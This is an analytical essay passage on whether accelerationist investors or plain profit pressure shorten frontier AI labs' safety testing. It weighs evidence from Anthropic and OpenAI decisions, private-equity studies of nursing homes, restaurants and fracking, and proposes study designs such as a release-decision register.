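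A smaller commitment in the same essay better distinguishes investor ideology from return pressure. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland calculates that continuing this as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The rule takes no product off the market, so an investor who cared only about the next few quarters might hardly notice it, but someone who thinks that delaying AI causes deaths should object to losing a month.

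Anthropic adopted the waiting period even though Founders Fund had invested, and there are no reports that the fund objected. This is only weak evidence that accelerationist shareholders lack influence at Anthropic, because they may have complained privately or sold their shares. The waiting period is also an experiment, which the company could easily drop if shareholders complained later.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This measure does restrict sales, and because it has no fixed end, it could cost shareholders more than the training delay, especially if OpenAI releases a better model in the meantime.

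### How customers and the market responded

Customers and investors had been reacting to the idea of a slowdown since September, when Amodei first called for one. Hornstein reported that the labs' pledges had worried some of their startup customers. A startup that has planned its next product around a better model is hurt if that model is late. Business customers may pay extra for a safe model, as Tsoy's theory predicts, but still be unhappy about waiting for it.

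Some observers thought the pledges were good for business. ABC News carried an Associated Press analysis suggesting that both labs wanted to look like cautious market leaders just as they needed capital before going public. If that is right, return pressure was encouraging the labs to promise restraint, but it would encourage them to practice restraint only if investors or customers could tell whether they were doing so.

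The venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, gave the clearest accelerationist reply, dismissing the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. Both men were arguing about national policy, where accelerationists have allies in power. Neither lab withdrew its call for a slowdown, and Anthropic announced its delay two months later.

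Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of that delay. Shareholders evidently don't punish every lab that slows down. They may have expected a worse delay, or thought better security would protect the company from theft and lawsuits. Some may have been pleased that a very expensive training run would start later.

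The rise might also have been unrelated to the delay. To measure a share price's response to an announcement, economists estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that movement from the day's change. If Anthropic's shares usually rose as much as those of other AI companies, and both rose 4% that day, the announcement would have added nothing. But Anthropic had traded for only six days before November 30, far too few to estimate how its shares normally moved.

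Pressure to slow down was growing at the same time. Nolan notes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom Anthropic once counted as its closest allies. On the day of the listing, Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, publicly asked it to slow down. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A company that can't easily replace its researchers might delay a training run to keep them, even if its founders saw no need for the delay and its shareholders would rather go ahead.

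### Whether the changes follow accelerationist money

No shift at OpenAI or Anthropic came closer in time to an accelerationist investor's arrival than to other funding, a rival's move or a safety incident. GPT-4o's short tests came about a year after a16z and Founders Fund bought shares and a day before Google's conference. OpenAI loosened its framework two years after that purchase, but only 15 days after SoftBank's investment. It slowed down a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack and more than four months after a16z's latest investment.

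Anthropic's February policy comes closest to an exception, but a single funding round brought in both investor ideology and new money. Coincidences in timing are also likely when labs raise money so often. Anthropic raised money three times between February 12 and November 30, 2026. An event on a random day in that period had about a 12% chance of falling within 12 days after one of those rounds. For five unrelated events, the chance that at least one would is about 48%.

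Competition explains the looser rules of 2025 and 2026 better than investors' beliefs do, because labs with different owners made similar changes. It explains the later slowdowns less well, since Anthropic announced its delay after OpenAI had discussed resuming frontier training. More dangerous models, a series of incidents and the founders' own beliefs more likely explain the slowdowns. This evidence doesn't rule out a small influence from accelerationist investors. For example, the dates can't show whether Astra's evaluation would have lasted 28 days instead of 25 without a16z's money.

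## Studies of investors and safety in other industries

Finance researchers can study far more companies in other industries than the handful of frontier labs, because thousands of nursing homes, restaurants, factories and oil wells have changed owners while public agencies recorded deaths, injuries and pollution.

Much of this research concerns private equity firms. Like venture funds, they raise money from outside backers, but they combine it with a lot of debt to buy whole companies, which they usually sell a few years later. They have no known ideology about safety matters such as kitchen hygiene, so studies of their purchases come close to isolating the effect of return pressure.

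### Deaths in nursing homes

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, followed 4.2 million patients who had short stays in US nursing homes under Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Between 2000 and 2017, private equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes in 128 deals. The researchers compared these homes before and after the purchases, using other homes as a control group, and counted patients who died during their stay or in the 90 days after it.

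In this comparison, deaths rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes had also begun admitting healthier patients, so the comparison probably understated the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using distance as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which home a patient enters but has no other effect on survival. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and the researchers found no link between distance and the health risks they could observe. Among patients who went to a private-equity-owned home because it was closer, deaths rose by 11%. Since 0.3 points is about 2% of the average, roughly 15 in every 100 patients died, and an 11% increase means one or two more deaths per 100.

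Staffing explains part of the increase. Nursing assistants, who help patients move and keep the home clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients. Quality fell mainly in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, which pays for a patient's stay whether or not the care is good.

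Distance accounts for which patients went to which homes, but not for why private equity firms bought certain homes. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the homes were getting worse before the purchases, which makes it less likely that the firms had just picked homes in decline. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites studies showing a similar pattern in hospitals, where private equity ownership raised patient complications by 25% and cut staff by 11.6%.

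Private equity owners can also improve nursing homes. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, measured staffing instead of deaths and grouped homes by how much local competition they faced. Where competition was strong, private equity owners raised spending on nursing staff by $2.08 per patient per day. Where it was weaker, they also hired more registered nurses, but paid for them entirely by cutting other nursing staff. The difference appeared even among homes bought in a single deal, so different buyers choosing different markets doesn't explain it.

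In December 2008, the US government began giving every nursing home a rating of one to five stars, based partly on staffing. Private-equity-owned homes then raised registered nurses' share of staffing by 1.8 percentage points more than comparable homes did, and improved more on health inspections. Profit-seeking owners evidently responded to a grade that customers could see. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades could affect AI labs in the same way, but only if labs with bad grades lost customers, staff or investors.

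Competition may affect AI labs differently from nursing homes. The government sets most nursing home prices, so the homes compete for patients by offering better care. Labs compete to release the most capable model first, and customers can't easily tell whether a lab tested it for nine days or 30. More competition could therefore lead profit-seeking owners to shorten testing while improving the features customers notice.

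### Cleaner restaurants and safer workplaces

Bernstein and Sheen (2014), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, examined Florida's surprise health inspections from 2002 to 2012, when private equity firms bought 94 restaurant chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. After a purchase, critical violations, the kind most likely to make customers ill, fell by about 15%. Minor violations hardly changed. The restaurants also had slightly fewer staff and lower menu prices than before, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more people or charging more.

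Bernstein and Sheen tested whether private equity firms had just chosen chains that were about to improve anyway. Many chains own some restaurants directly and let independent businesses, called franchisees, run the rest. Both kinds have the same brand and menu, but the chain's owner has much less power over franchisees. Burger King's franchisees, for instance, resisted an order to sell a double cheeseburger for $1. If the firms had only picked improving chains, both kinds of restaurant should have improved equally. Instead, critical violations fell by about 0.54 per inspection in restaurants the chains owned and by 0.22 in franchised ones, and the drop in franchised restaurants was too small to distinguish from zero.

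This is good evidence of an influence effect, and it suggests that influence depends on control. Investors in a founder-controlled lab are like a restaurant chain dealing with a franchisee, in that they gain from its success but can't give it orders. Franchisees with a company-owned restaurant in the same zip code did eventually catch up, probably because they were competing for the same customers. If AI labs copy each other in this way, comparing them will understate how much an investor has changed one of them.

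Workplaces also became safer after private equity buyouts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of publicly traded US companies between 1997 and 2007. It compared 13,452 workplaces at 244 of these companies with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%. Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer safety violations, which suggests that the companies weren't merely reporting fewer injuries.

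The private equity owners seem to have benefited from the drop in injuries. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to go public again, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. The drop in injuries may not have caused this, since a well-run company might both have fewer accidents and attract more buyers. But executives told Cohn and colleagues that reducing injuries had sometimes been an explicit goal, and that the new owners monitored operations more closely. Injury rates fell less at companies with more debt.

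Both studies suggest that new owners need time to change safety practices. The drop in restaurant violations became statistically clear only from the third year, and the drop in injuries appeared in the second. A16z co-led OpenAI's latest funding round in March 2026, so nine months without a visible effect on testing is weak evidence that there won't be one. But labs release models more often than factories replace their safety procedures, and an investor could affect a release date much faster.

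The Dutch study *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* followed 56,000 employees and found no evidence that buyouts improved or damaged their health, although many lost income or jobs.

### The pressure of a quarterly forecast

Listed companies face a different form of return pressure. Analysts forecast each company's quarterly earnings, and even a small miss can cause its share price to fall sharply. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below forecasts.

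Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether managers cut corners on safety to avoid missing an earnings forecast. They couldn't observe managers' motives, so they looked for companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since some of these must have strained to do so. The sample covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces.

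Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that just met or barely beat their earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the other companies. The companies with more injuries also got more output from each worker and cut spending that managers could easily postpone. Caskey and Ozel think this spending included safety training and supervision, but company accounts don't list those items separately.

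Other researchers have found similar effects with the same method. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to an earnings forecast. It also describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

Attention from the stock market can also coincide with safer workplaces. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. Managers of those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, because managers can have a reason to prevent accidents that analysts ask about and still have a reason to postpone training until next quarter when the company is about to miss an earnings forecast by a cent.

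How long investors will wait may matter as much as how much they want profit. In Cohn and colleagues' sample, injuries fell most at companies that were followed by many analysts, or whose shareholders traded frequently, before private equity bought them. The buyouts may have reduced injuries by freeing managers from the pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, although Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

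Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its founders control the vote but may still want to avoid the fall in share price that follows a missed forecast. Bringing a launch forward from early July to mid-June would move some revenue into an earlier quarter. Shareholders could create pressure to launch early by selling after bad results, whether they are accelerationist or neutral.

### Why profit sometimes makes companies safer

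Private equity owners made restaurants and factories safer but nursing homes deadlier. *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) proposes that the difference depends on how much a company has to pay for the harm it does. An owner who wants more profit than the previous owner will do more to prevent harm that is expensive for the company, but will also tolerate more harm that costs the company little.

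Bellon tested this on 166,279 US oil and gas wells fracked between 2010 and 2021. Fracking cracks rock by pumping in water and chemicals, some of them toxic. Private-equity-owned companies used relatively less of the toxic chemicals in states where they faced a higher risk of punishment: 24.8% less in states with above-median enforcement, and 52.2% less in states where most voters supported Democrats, whose governments tend to regulate pollution more strictly.

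States differ in many other ways, so Bellon also looked at a change in the law. In 2015 the US government adopted a rule that would have restricted fracking on federal and Native American land. A judge blocked it in 2016 and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2017. Companies on that land then had little reason to expect new regulation until 2018, when California and environmental groups challenged the withdrawal in court. During this period, private-equity-backed projects on the affected land increased their use of toxic chemicals by about 40% relative to those elsewhere. The risk that pollution would cost the owners money had fallen, while their beliefs about pollution had not changed.

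The published version of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* limits the main result to companies that were already private before the purchase. The result may not hold when private equity firms buy listed companies, whose managers had been under different pressures.

| Setting | Change in harm | What harm costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes after a buyout | Deaths up 11% | Little, because families struggle to judge care and the government pays most of the bill |
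| Restaurants after a buyout | Critical violations down about 15% | Fines, bad reviews and sometimes closure |
| Factories and other workplaces after a buyout | Injuries down 11–15% | Fines, compensation and possibly a worse price when the owner sells |
| Companies that just met a forecast | Injuries about 12% higher | Compensation and hiring problems, mostly after the quarter ends |
| Wells in states with strict enforcement | Toxic chemicals down about 25% | Fines and lawsuits |
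| Wells on land where regulation had become unlikely | Toxic chemicals up about 40% | Less than before |

Caskey and Ozel's results fit this explanation too. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states where employers paid high premiums for workers' compensation insurance. Those premiums rise after accidents, so each accident costs the employer more. Rates were also more than 6% lower where unions were strong. They were lower, too, at companies that depended on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record.

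Gandhi and colleagues explain the same pattern differently, by whether customers can see the harm and go elsewhere. This explains why nursing homes improved after they got star ratings, even though liability law hadn't changed. Bellon's explanation works better for pollution, since people who buy gas don't know which chemicals went into the well. Both could be right, because losing a customer and paying a fine both reduce an owner's profit.

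AI labs share some features with restaurants and others with nursing homes. Return pressure should make a lab more careful about errors its customers notice, as the economic theory predicts. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't its customers, and the lab might be unable to pay for all the damage. For that kind of risk, a profit-seeking owner has incentives more like those of a company fracking on federal land in 2017.

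If so, a lab could cut its tests for catastrophic risks even if none of its shareholders were accelerationists. Bellon's fracking result also suggests that profit-seeking owners adjust quickly when the expected penalty falls, so a successful accelerationist campaign against liability rules could change what neutral investors want.

None of the percentages in the table applies directly to AI. A private equity firm usually owns the whole company, chooses its managers and leaves it with large debts, whereas an accelerationist fund typically owns a few percent of a frontier lab and has few or no votes.

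### What investors can change without control

Bellon's study includes a closer match for that kind of investor. In a DrillCo contract, a private equity firm pays for wells in return for a share of the cash they produce, but gets no control over the company's managers. Companies with these contracts didn't reduce pollution in strict states, although companies that private equity firms controlled did. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which puts them in a similar position.

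Investors without votes can still set conditions. Bellon, in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, studied a 1996 US law that made lenders less likely to have to pay for cleaning up polluted property pledged as collateral. Companies whose lenders benefited from the law cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7% and polluted more. Lenders exposed to clean-up costs offered worse loan terms. An AI lab's suppliers and lenders currently have little reason to influence its safety spending, but they could do so in the same way if they had to pay for some of the harm.

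Venture funds are more involved in a company than lenders but have less power than private equity owners. They usually hold a minority of the shares, though partners often join the board and advise the founders. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016) tested whether this involvement affects how startups perform. They studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between a fund and a startup it had already backed. Because the investment came before the route, the fund's choice of startup can't explain the results. After the route opened, the startups produced about 3% more patents and were slightly more likely to go public or be acquired. The effect came mainly from lead investors, who are usually the most involved.

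Investors without majority control can therefore affect a company just by spending more time with it. This is the best reason to take accelerationist investors seriously even when founders can outvote them. But the founders had no reason to resist the help, since founders generally want more patents and a successful sale. They might be less receptive to an investor who wanted them to drop safety tests they believed in. Most frontier labs and their main venture investors are also already close together in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the investor who travels least may have the most influence.

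Startups with more experienced venture investors go public more often, either because those investors help the startups (influence) or because they get to invest in the best ones (selection). Sørensen (2007) compared the size of the two effects in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, separating them by looking at who else was in the market.

Suppose two startups are equally promising. The first is looking for money alongside many stronger startups, so the experienced investors choose those and it has to accept a novice. The second has weaker competitors and gets an experienced investor. Sørensen assumes that competitors affect how well a startup does only by affecting who funds it. If the second startup is more likely to go public, its investor's experience probably helped.

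Both effects were real, but selection was almost twice as important as influence. If the same ratio applied to two labs whose testing windows differed by 21 days, selection would account for about 14 days and influence for seven. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, since Sørensen studied investors' experience, not their beliefs. Selection could easily account for a larger share at frontier labs, whose founders often choose among several funds. *Strategic Investment in Competitors* (Leccese, 2025) cites research in which the median venture-funded entrepreneur had received only one offer.

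Leccese studies funds that back competing startups, as a16z and Sequoia have done with frontier labs. A fund that has already invested in a field may get better at choosing companies there, which he calls the "selection effect". It may also help one of its companies at another's expense, which he calls the "influence effect". Both terms apply to labs in much the same way.

Leccese sorted technology startups that raised money between 2008 and 2021 into about 200 narrow fields and compared those that shared an investor with a competitor to those that didn't. The second company a fund backed in a field raised at least 48% more venture capital than companies without a shared investor, while the first did worse after the fund invested in its competitor. When a fund made both investments at around the same time, both companies benefited.

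Better selection can explain why the second company did well, but not why the first one declined after the fund chose it. Leccese interprets the decline as a result of the fund moving its support to the newer company. Alternatively, the first company might already have been failing, which would give the fund a reason to look for another. To deal with such problems, he used each fund's habit of backing competitors in other fields as an instrumental variable, since that habit shouldn't depend on how good a particular startup is.

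An investor with shares in several labs could therefore speed one up and slow another down by deciding which gets its money, contacts and information. The labs' average pace might not change. However, Leccese measured fundraising, not safety, and a fund's support matters less to a lab like OpenAI, which can raise tens of billions of dollars elsewhere.

### Investors' beliefs in their votes

*Investor Ideology* (Bolton, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses shareholder votes to measure investors' beliefs. It covers the votes of 229 mutual fund families and 37 public pension funds on 15,035 proposals that US listed companies put to their shareholders in fiscal year 2012.

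Researchers have analyzed investors' votes with a method that political scientists use to place members of Congress on a line from left to right. The method gives each investor a position and each proposal a dividing point. Suppose positions run from −1 to 1 and a proposal to publish a climate report has its dividing point at −0.3. The model predicts that an investor at −0.6 will vote for the report and an investor at 0.4 will vote against it, though it allows for some random error. A computer adjusts the positions of investors and proposals in turn to make the votes that investors actually cast as probable as possible under the model.

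The computer uses only the votes, not the text of the proposals, so Bolton and colleagues had to work out afterward what the line meant. Investors at the far left had most consistently supported social and environmental proposals. Those at the far right had opposed proposals that could cost shareholders money. The researchers called these investors "money conscious", though Ravina, one of the four, had called them "greedy" in an earlier summary. Most pension funds were on the left, while the largest mutual funds were on the right. A second, less important line separated investors who were strict with managers from those who usually supported them.

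"Money-conscious" is one end of the scale because the investors disagreed most about how heavily social responsibility should weigh against shareholders' money. In economic theory, an investor who cares only about profit is neutral, and ideology is a departure from that in either direction, but on Bolton and colleagues' scale that investor is at one extreme.

This makes the scale a poor tool for identifying accelerationists. An accelerationist and a pure profit-seeker would probably both vote against an expensive new safety program, which would put both on the right. Separating them would require votes on proposals that cost shareholders nothing but slowed a company down. Bolton and colleagues also point out that investors who vote differently may have the same goals but different beliefs about how to achieve them. A shareholder who opposes a safety test may not care about the public, or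 may care a lot and think the test is useless.

There are also practical limits. US rules bar shareholders from making proposals about a company's ordinary business, which could well include how long it tests a product. Mutual funds must disclose how they vote, but venture funds don't have to, and most frontier labs are private or part of a much larger company. Bolton and colleagues found that funds in the same family nearly always vote the same way. Venture partners may be more independent, as Anjney Midha's statements about releasing models suggest.

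### Investors who pay for their beliefs

*Impact Investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) examined how much money investors in venture funds would give up for a belief, which votes don't reveal because they cost an investor little. Impact funds, which aim for a social or environmental benefit as well as a profit, earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary venture funds. Some of that gap could have been bad luck, so the paper also estimated how much return investors had been willing to give up when they chose the funds, which was 2.5 to 3.7 points a year.

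An investor who puts in $100 million for ten years ends up with about $259 million at 10% a year, but only $197 million at 7%. Foundations, development organizations and public pension funds gave up the most return, while investors with a strict legal duty to seek returns gave up less.

Some investors therefore sacrifice profit for their beliefs, which makes it plausible that an accelerationist would too. But people who choose an impact fund know they may earn less, whereas an accelerationist venture firm promises its backers high returns. Its partners usually argue that faster AI will also make more money. Barber, Morse and Yasuda also measured where investors put their money and what they earned, not whether the companies behaved better.

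### Shared politics between investors and founders

Wu, Symitsi and Bozos (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing*, found that greater political agreement between a venture firm's partners and a company's chief executive raised the chance of a deal by about 13%. They studied 37,717 US venture deals between 2000 and 2021, involving 2,516 venture firms and 9,138 companies, and measured political agreement using records of political donations. They compared each funded company with similar companies that the firm could have funded in the same year, industry and state but didn't.

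Founders might pretend to share an investor's politics, or a third factor might explain both the agreement and the deal. To address these problems, Wu and colleagues studied the expansion of Sinclair, a US television company whose arrival tends to move local opinion to the right. Where Sinclair expanded depended mostly on where it could buy stations, not on changes in the local economy. After it arrived, affected pairs of investors and companies agreed more about politics than unaffected pairs and were 29.3% more likely to make a deal.

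Zhang (2025), in *Political Distance and Venture Capital Match Formation*, reached a similar conclusion using election results in the counties where funds and startups were based. A typical increase in political distance between the two counties lowered the chance of a deal by about 8%. Both findings are evidence of a selection effect.

Companies also do worse when their investors and founders are closer politically. Wu and colleagues found that these companies were about 5% less likely to go public or find a buyer, and took longer to do so. In *Political Polarization and Venture Capital Investment*, Chen, Cumming and colleagues (2025) used US data from 1990 to 2021 and also found fewer co-investors, funding rounds and successful sales.

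Zhang thinks selection explains this pattern. If investors are wary of founders from politically distant places, they fund only the most impressive ones, and those companies then do better. Wu and colleagues think influence also matters, because people who agree become overconfident and stop questioning each other. They tested this by looking at venture firms where a change of partners moved the firm's politics closer to those of a chief executive it had already funded. After the change, the company became less likely to succeed. Selection can't explain that, but the departing partners may also have taken useful experience with them.

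The overconfidence explanation implies that accelerationist investors in an AI lab might make shorter tests more likely without ever requesting them, because they don't ask the founder what the tests found. Cautious investors who agree with cautious founders could similarly overlook the downsides of delay.

Political donations are only a rough guide to beliefs about AI, however, since two people can give to the same party and disagree about how long to test a model. Going public or finding a buyer also isn't a measure of safety, and a reckless company may do either sooner than a careful one.

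That mismatch affects nearly all the research on investors' beliefs. Studies of return pressure measure deaths, injuries and toxic chemicals, because governments collect those figures for everyone. Studies of belief mostly measure who gets funded, how investors vote or how much they earn. Of these, an essay in Wu (2026), *Essays on Political Economy and Venture Capital*, comes closest to measuring a company's effect on the public. It examines venture firms that share the politics of the US government. After Barack Obama's election in 2008, companies backed by politically aligned firms filed more patents for environmental technology. Wu attributes this partly to the investors' optimism and partly to easier access to government support, so the effects of belief and money are hard to separate even in this study.

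## Research that could settle the question

Someone inside a lab usually knows when a model was ready, who objected to releasing it and who made the final decision, but outsiders seldom do. The most useful study would therefore use the labs' own records, kept the same way for every release, not just those that ended in a lawsuit.

### A register of release decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs record every consequential decision before acting on it. Each entry would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. It would also list the objections and state whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. The lab would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the whole entry, and the public would get a summary. The summary would name the decision's owner but not the objectors, so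 that junior staff could object without fear of punishment.

The proposal also asks labs to publish how long each model took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither figure exactly measures the testing window, because a lab might call a model ready for release only after finishing its safety tests. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to record the building time in stages, and one stage could end on the day a model is ready for those tests. Researchers could then count the days from that date to the release.

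Studying investors would also require labs to log when an investor discussed a release with the people deciding on it, what the investor asked for, and whether the lab was negotiating a funding round at the time. The proposal does not include such a log.

With those entries, researchers could compare each lab's testing windows before and after a new investor arrives, and subtract the change at labs with no new investor. Investor ideology would be the best explanation if windows shrank more after accelerationists invested than after neutral investors did on the same terms, especially for releases that earn little. Return pressure would fit better if windows shrank equally whoever invested, or shrank before funding rounds and recovered afterward. If windows stayed the same whenever investors changed but moved when a different executive took over the decision, that would suggest that founders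 and managers drive the decisions.

A lab could start a register next week without anyone's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this would reveal little to competitors, because the register discloses how the lab makes decisions but not what its models can do. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a reason to be optimistic. They expect labs to manipulate the figures, such as by starting a clock late or logging an objection after the decision, and want the supervisor to keep the raw timestamps. Few labs have described anyone in-house who could do that job, and seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

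A voluntary register would also produce a biased sample. The labs most willing to publish their testing dates are probably the ones that test the longest, and a lab that had just given in to an investor could stop publishing.

### How many releases a study would need

Suppose a lab's testing windows vary with a standard deviation of 20 days, so about two thirds fall within 20 days of the average. How large a change could a researcher reliably detect by comparing ten releases from before an investor's arrival with ten from after?

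An average of ten releases varies less than a single release does. Its standard error, the typical distance between the average in the sample and the true one, is 20/√10, or about 6.3 days. Both averages have an error of that size, so the standard error of the difference between them is

20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 8.9 days

To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the researcher has to ignore any measured change smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or about 17.5 days. If the investor had really shortened the tests by 17.5 days, the measured change would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. For the study to detect the change four times out of five, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or about 25 days.

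With forty releases on each side, the standard error falls to 4.5 days and the detectable change to 12 or 13 days. Four times as much data therefore only doubles the precision. Detecting a change of three days, the effect of investor belief in the invented case of the nine-day and 30-day labs, would take almost 700 releases on each side. A lab with eight releases a year would need ten years to produce even forty on each side.

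These figures are also too optimistic, because the formula treats releases as independent. Releases from one lab share a testing team, computing power and rivals. If half the testers quit in March, the next several windows may all be short. Suppose each window's departure from the average has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous window's. Forty releases then carry about as much information as 13 independent ones (40 × (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5)), and the smallest detectable change goes back up to about 22 days.

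Forty later releases can show precisely that a lab changed, but the investor arrives only once, so if a rival launched a better model in the same month, the releases can't show which event was responsible. Subtracting the change at a second lab helps separate the two, but it makes the estimate less precise. With ten releases before and ten after at each lab, the calculation involves four uncertain averages instead of two, and the detectable change rises from 25 days to about 35 unless the two labs' windows tend to move together. Only data from more labs and more investor arrivals would solve the problem, and as the permutation test on seven labs showed, the number of labs is small.

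Researchers can do more to reduce the standard deviation of 20 days. Much of that variation presumably comes from comparing major new models with small upgrades. If recording each model's novelty and danger explained enough of it to cut the standard deviation to 10 days, ten releases on each side would be enough to detect a difference that otherwise requires forty on each side. A register that included those details from the start would then save researchers several years of waiting for more releases.

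### Owners who change for reasons of their own

A selection effect would be easier to rule out if a lab's shares changed hands for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

The closest thing to such a sale at a frontier lab followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had ties to effective altruism and backed efforts to reduce the danger from AI, Fortune (2025) reported. To raise money for FTX's customers, its bankruptcy administrators sold two thirds of the stake to 24 buyers in early 2024. The largest buyer, an investment company tied to the Abu Dhabi government, paid nearly $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street agreed to pay nearly $100 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic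 shares*. The rest of the stake sold soon afterward for $452.2 million, including $135 million from the venture fund G Squared, BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* reported.

In theory, this is a very good case to study. Because of a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, shares in Anthropic passed from an owner worried about AI to owners with no well-known views on it. Anthropic received none of the proceeds, so the sale changed who owned the shares without changing how much money the lab had. Nearly every other change of investor changes both.

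The shares FTX sold carried no votes, however, as Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, confirmed in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The sale transferred no control rights, so Anthropic might have gone on testing exactly as before even if investors with votes have a large effect. Suppose the chance of seeing no change was 95% if investors' beliefs never matter and 90% if they matter mostly through votes. Seeing no change would then shift even odds only to 51–49. With voting shares, the second figure might be 40%, and the same result would shift even odds to 70–30. A visible change after the FTX sale would have been more informative, since it could only have come through persuasion or the hope of future money.

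The timing of FTX's sale of its Anthropic stake and the choice of buyers weren't fully independent of the lab either. FTX's administrators had asked for freedom to sell at "optimal" times, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*, and those times depend partly on how well the lab is doing. Anthropic's founders could reject buyers, and The Decoder reported that the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds.

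There is also almost no data for a before-and-after comparison. Bankman-Fried lost any informal influence when FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before the sale. Anthropic has no public releases from before the collapse to measure, because it first released a Claude model to the public in March 2023. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse and would have outweighed any effect of his lost influence. By the time of the sale, Amazon and Google were putting billions of dollars into Anthropic.

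A better case would be one where an investor with votes or a board seat had to give them up. A fund nearing the end of its ten years might have to sell, a regulator might order an investor to give up a seat at a competitor, or a partner on a lab's board might fall ill. Court filings and the funds' own records would show why the investor left, and the lab would have to supply its testing dates. If tests got longer after a neutral director replaced an accelerationist, the likely reason would be belief. If test length depended on how soon the new owner needed to cash out, the likely reason would be return pressure. No change would suggest that the founders drive these decisions, provided the new owner had enough power to affect them. Such cases are most likely at young labs, because large ones have mostly put control out of investors' reach.

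### Cases chosen before anyone sees the outcome

Changes of ownership are rare, but labs make decisions all the time. Some of those decisions can help distinguish the two motives, because a profit-seeker would wait and an accelerationist would release. But anyone who looks for such cases afterward can find support for the explanation they prefer. If each of 20 decisions has a 10% chance of looking ideological by accident, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

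Medical researchers pre-register trials by writing down beforehand what would count as success. A panel could similarly assess release decisions from descriptions that omit the lab's name and the outcome. For each decision, the panel would estimate how much revenue a delay would cost and how much a test would reduce the risk. It would keep the case only if the same choice was profitable across the whole range of estimates.

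Suppose an incident would cost a lab $50 billion, and the panel thinks a month of testing would cut the risk by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. Waiting would then be worth at least $0.4 billion. If a month's delay would cost $0.1–0.3 billion, a profit-seeking lab should wait under any of these estimates, so the panel would include the case. If the panel's low estimate were 0.4 points, waiting might be worth only $0.2 billion, which is less than the delay could cost, and the panel would have to exclude the case. After selecting the cases, the panel would publish dated predictions before anyone matched the cases to labs and investors.

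The list should also include decisions where both motives favor release, such as when a delay would cost $2 billion a month. Suppose labs with accelerationist investors release early more often than other labs. If they do so only in the discriminating cases, where belief favors release and returns favor waiting, belief is a good explanation. If the gap is just as large when both motives favor release, those labs probably differ in some other respect, such as being short of cash. If return pressure drives decisions, we would expect labs to wait in the discriminating cases whoever owns them.

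This design separates the effect of belief from that of profit, but it doesn't separate the investor's belief from the founder's. The researcher therefore has to sort the labs by what their founders said before the investment. The most informative labs would be those where the founder and investor disagree and the investor has some power over the lab. Anthropic and Founders Fund disagree, but Founders Fund lacks that power.

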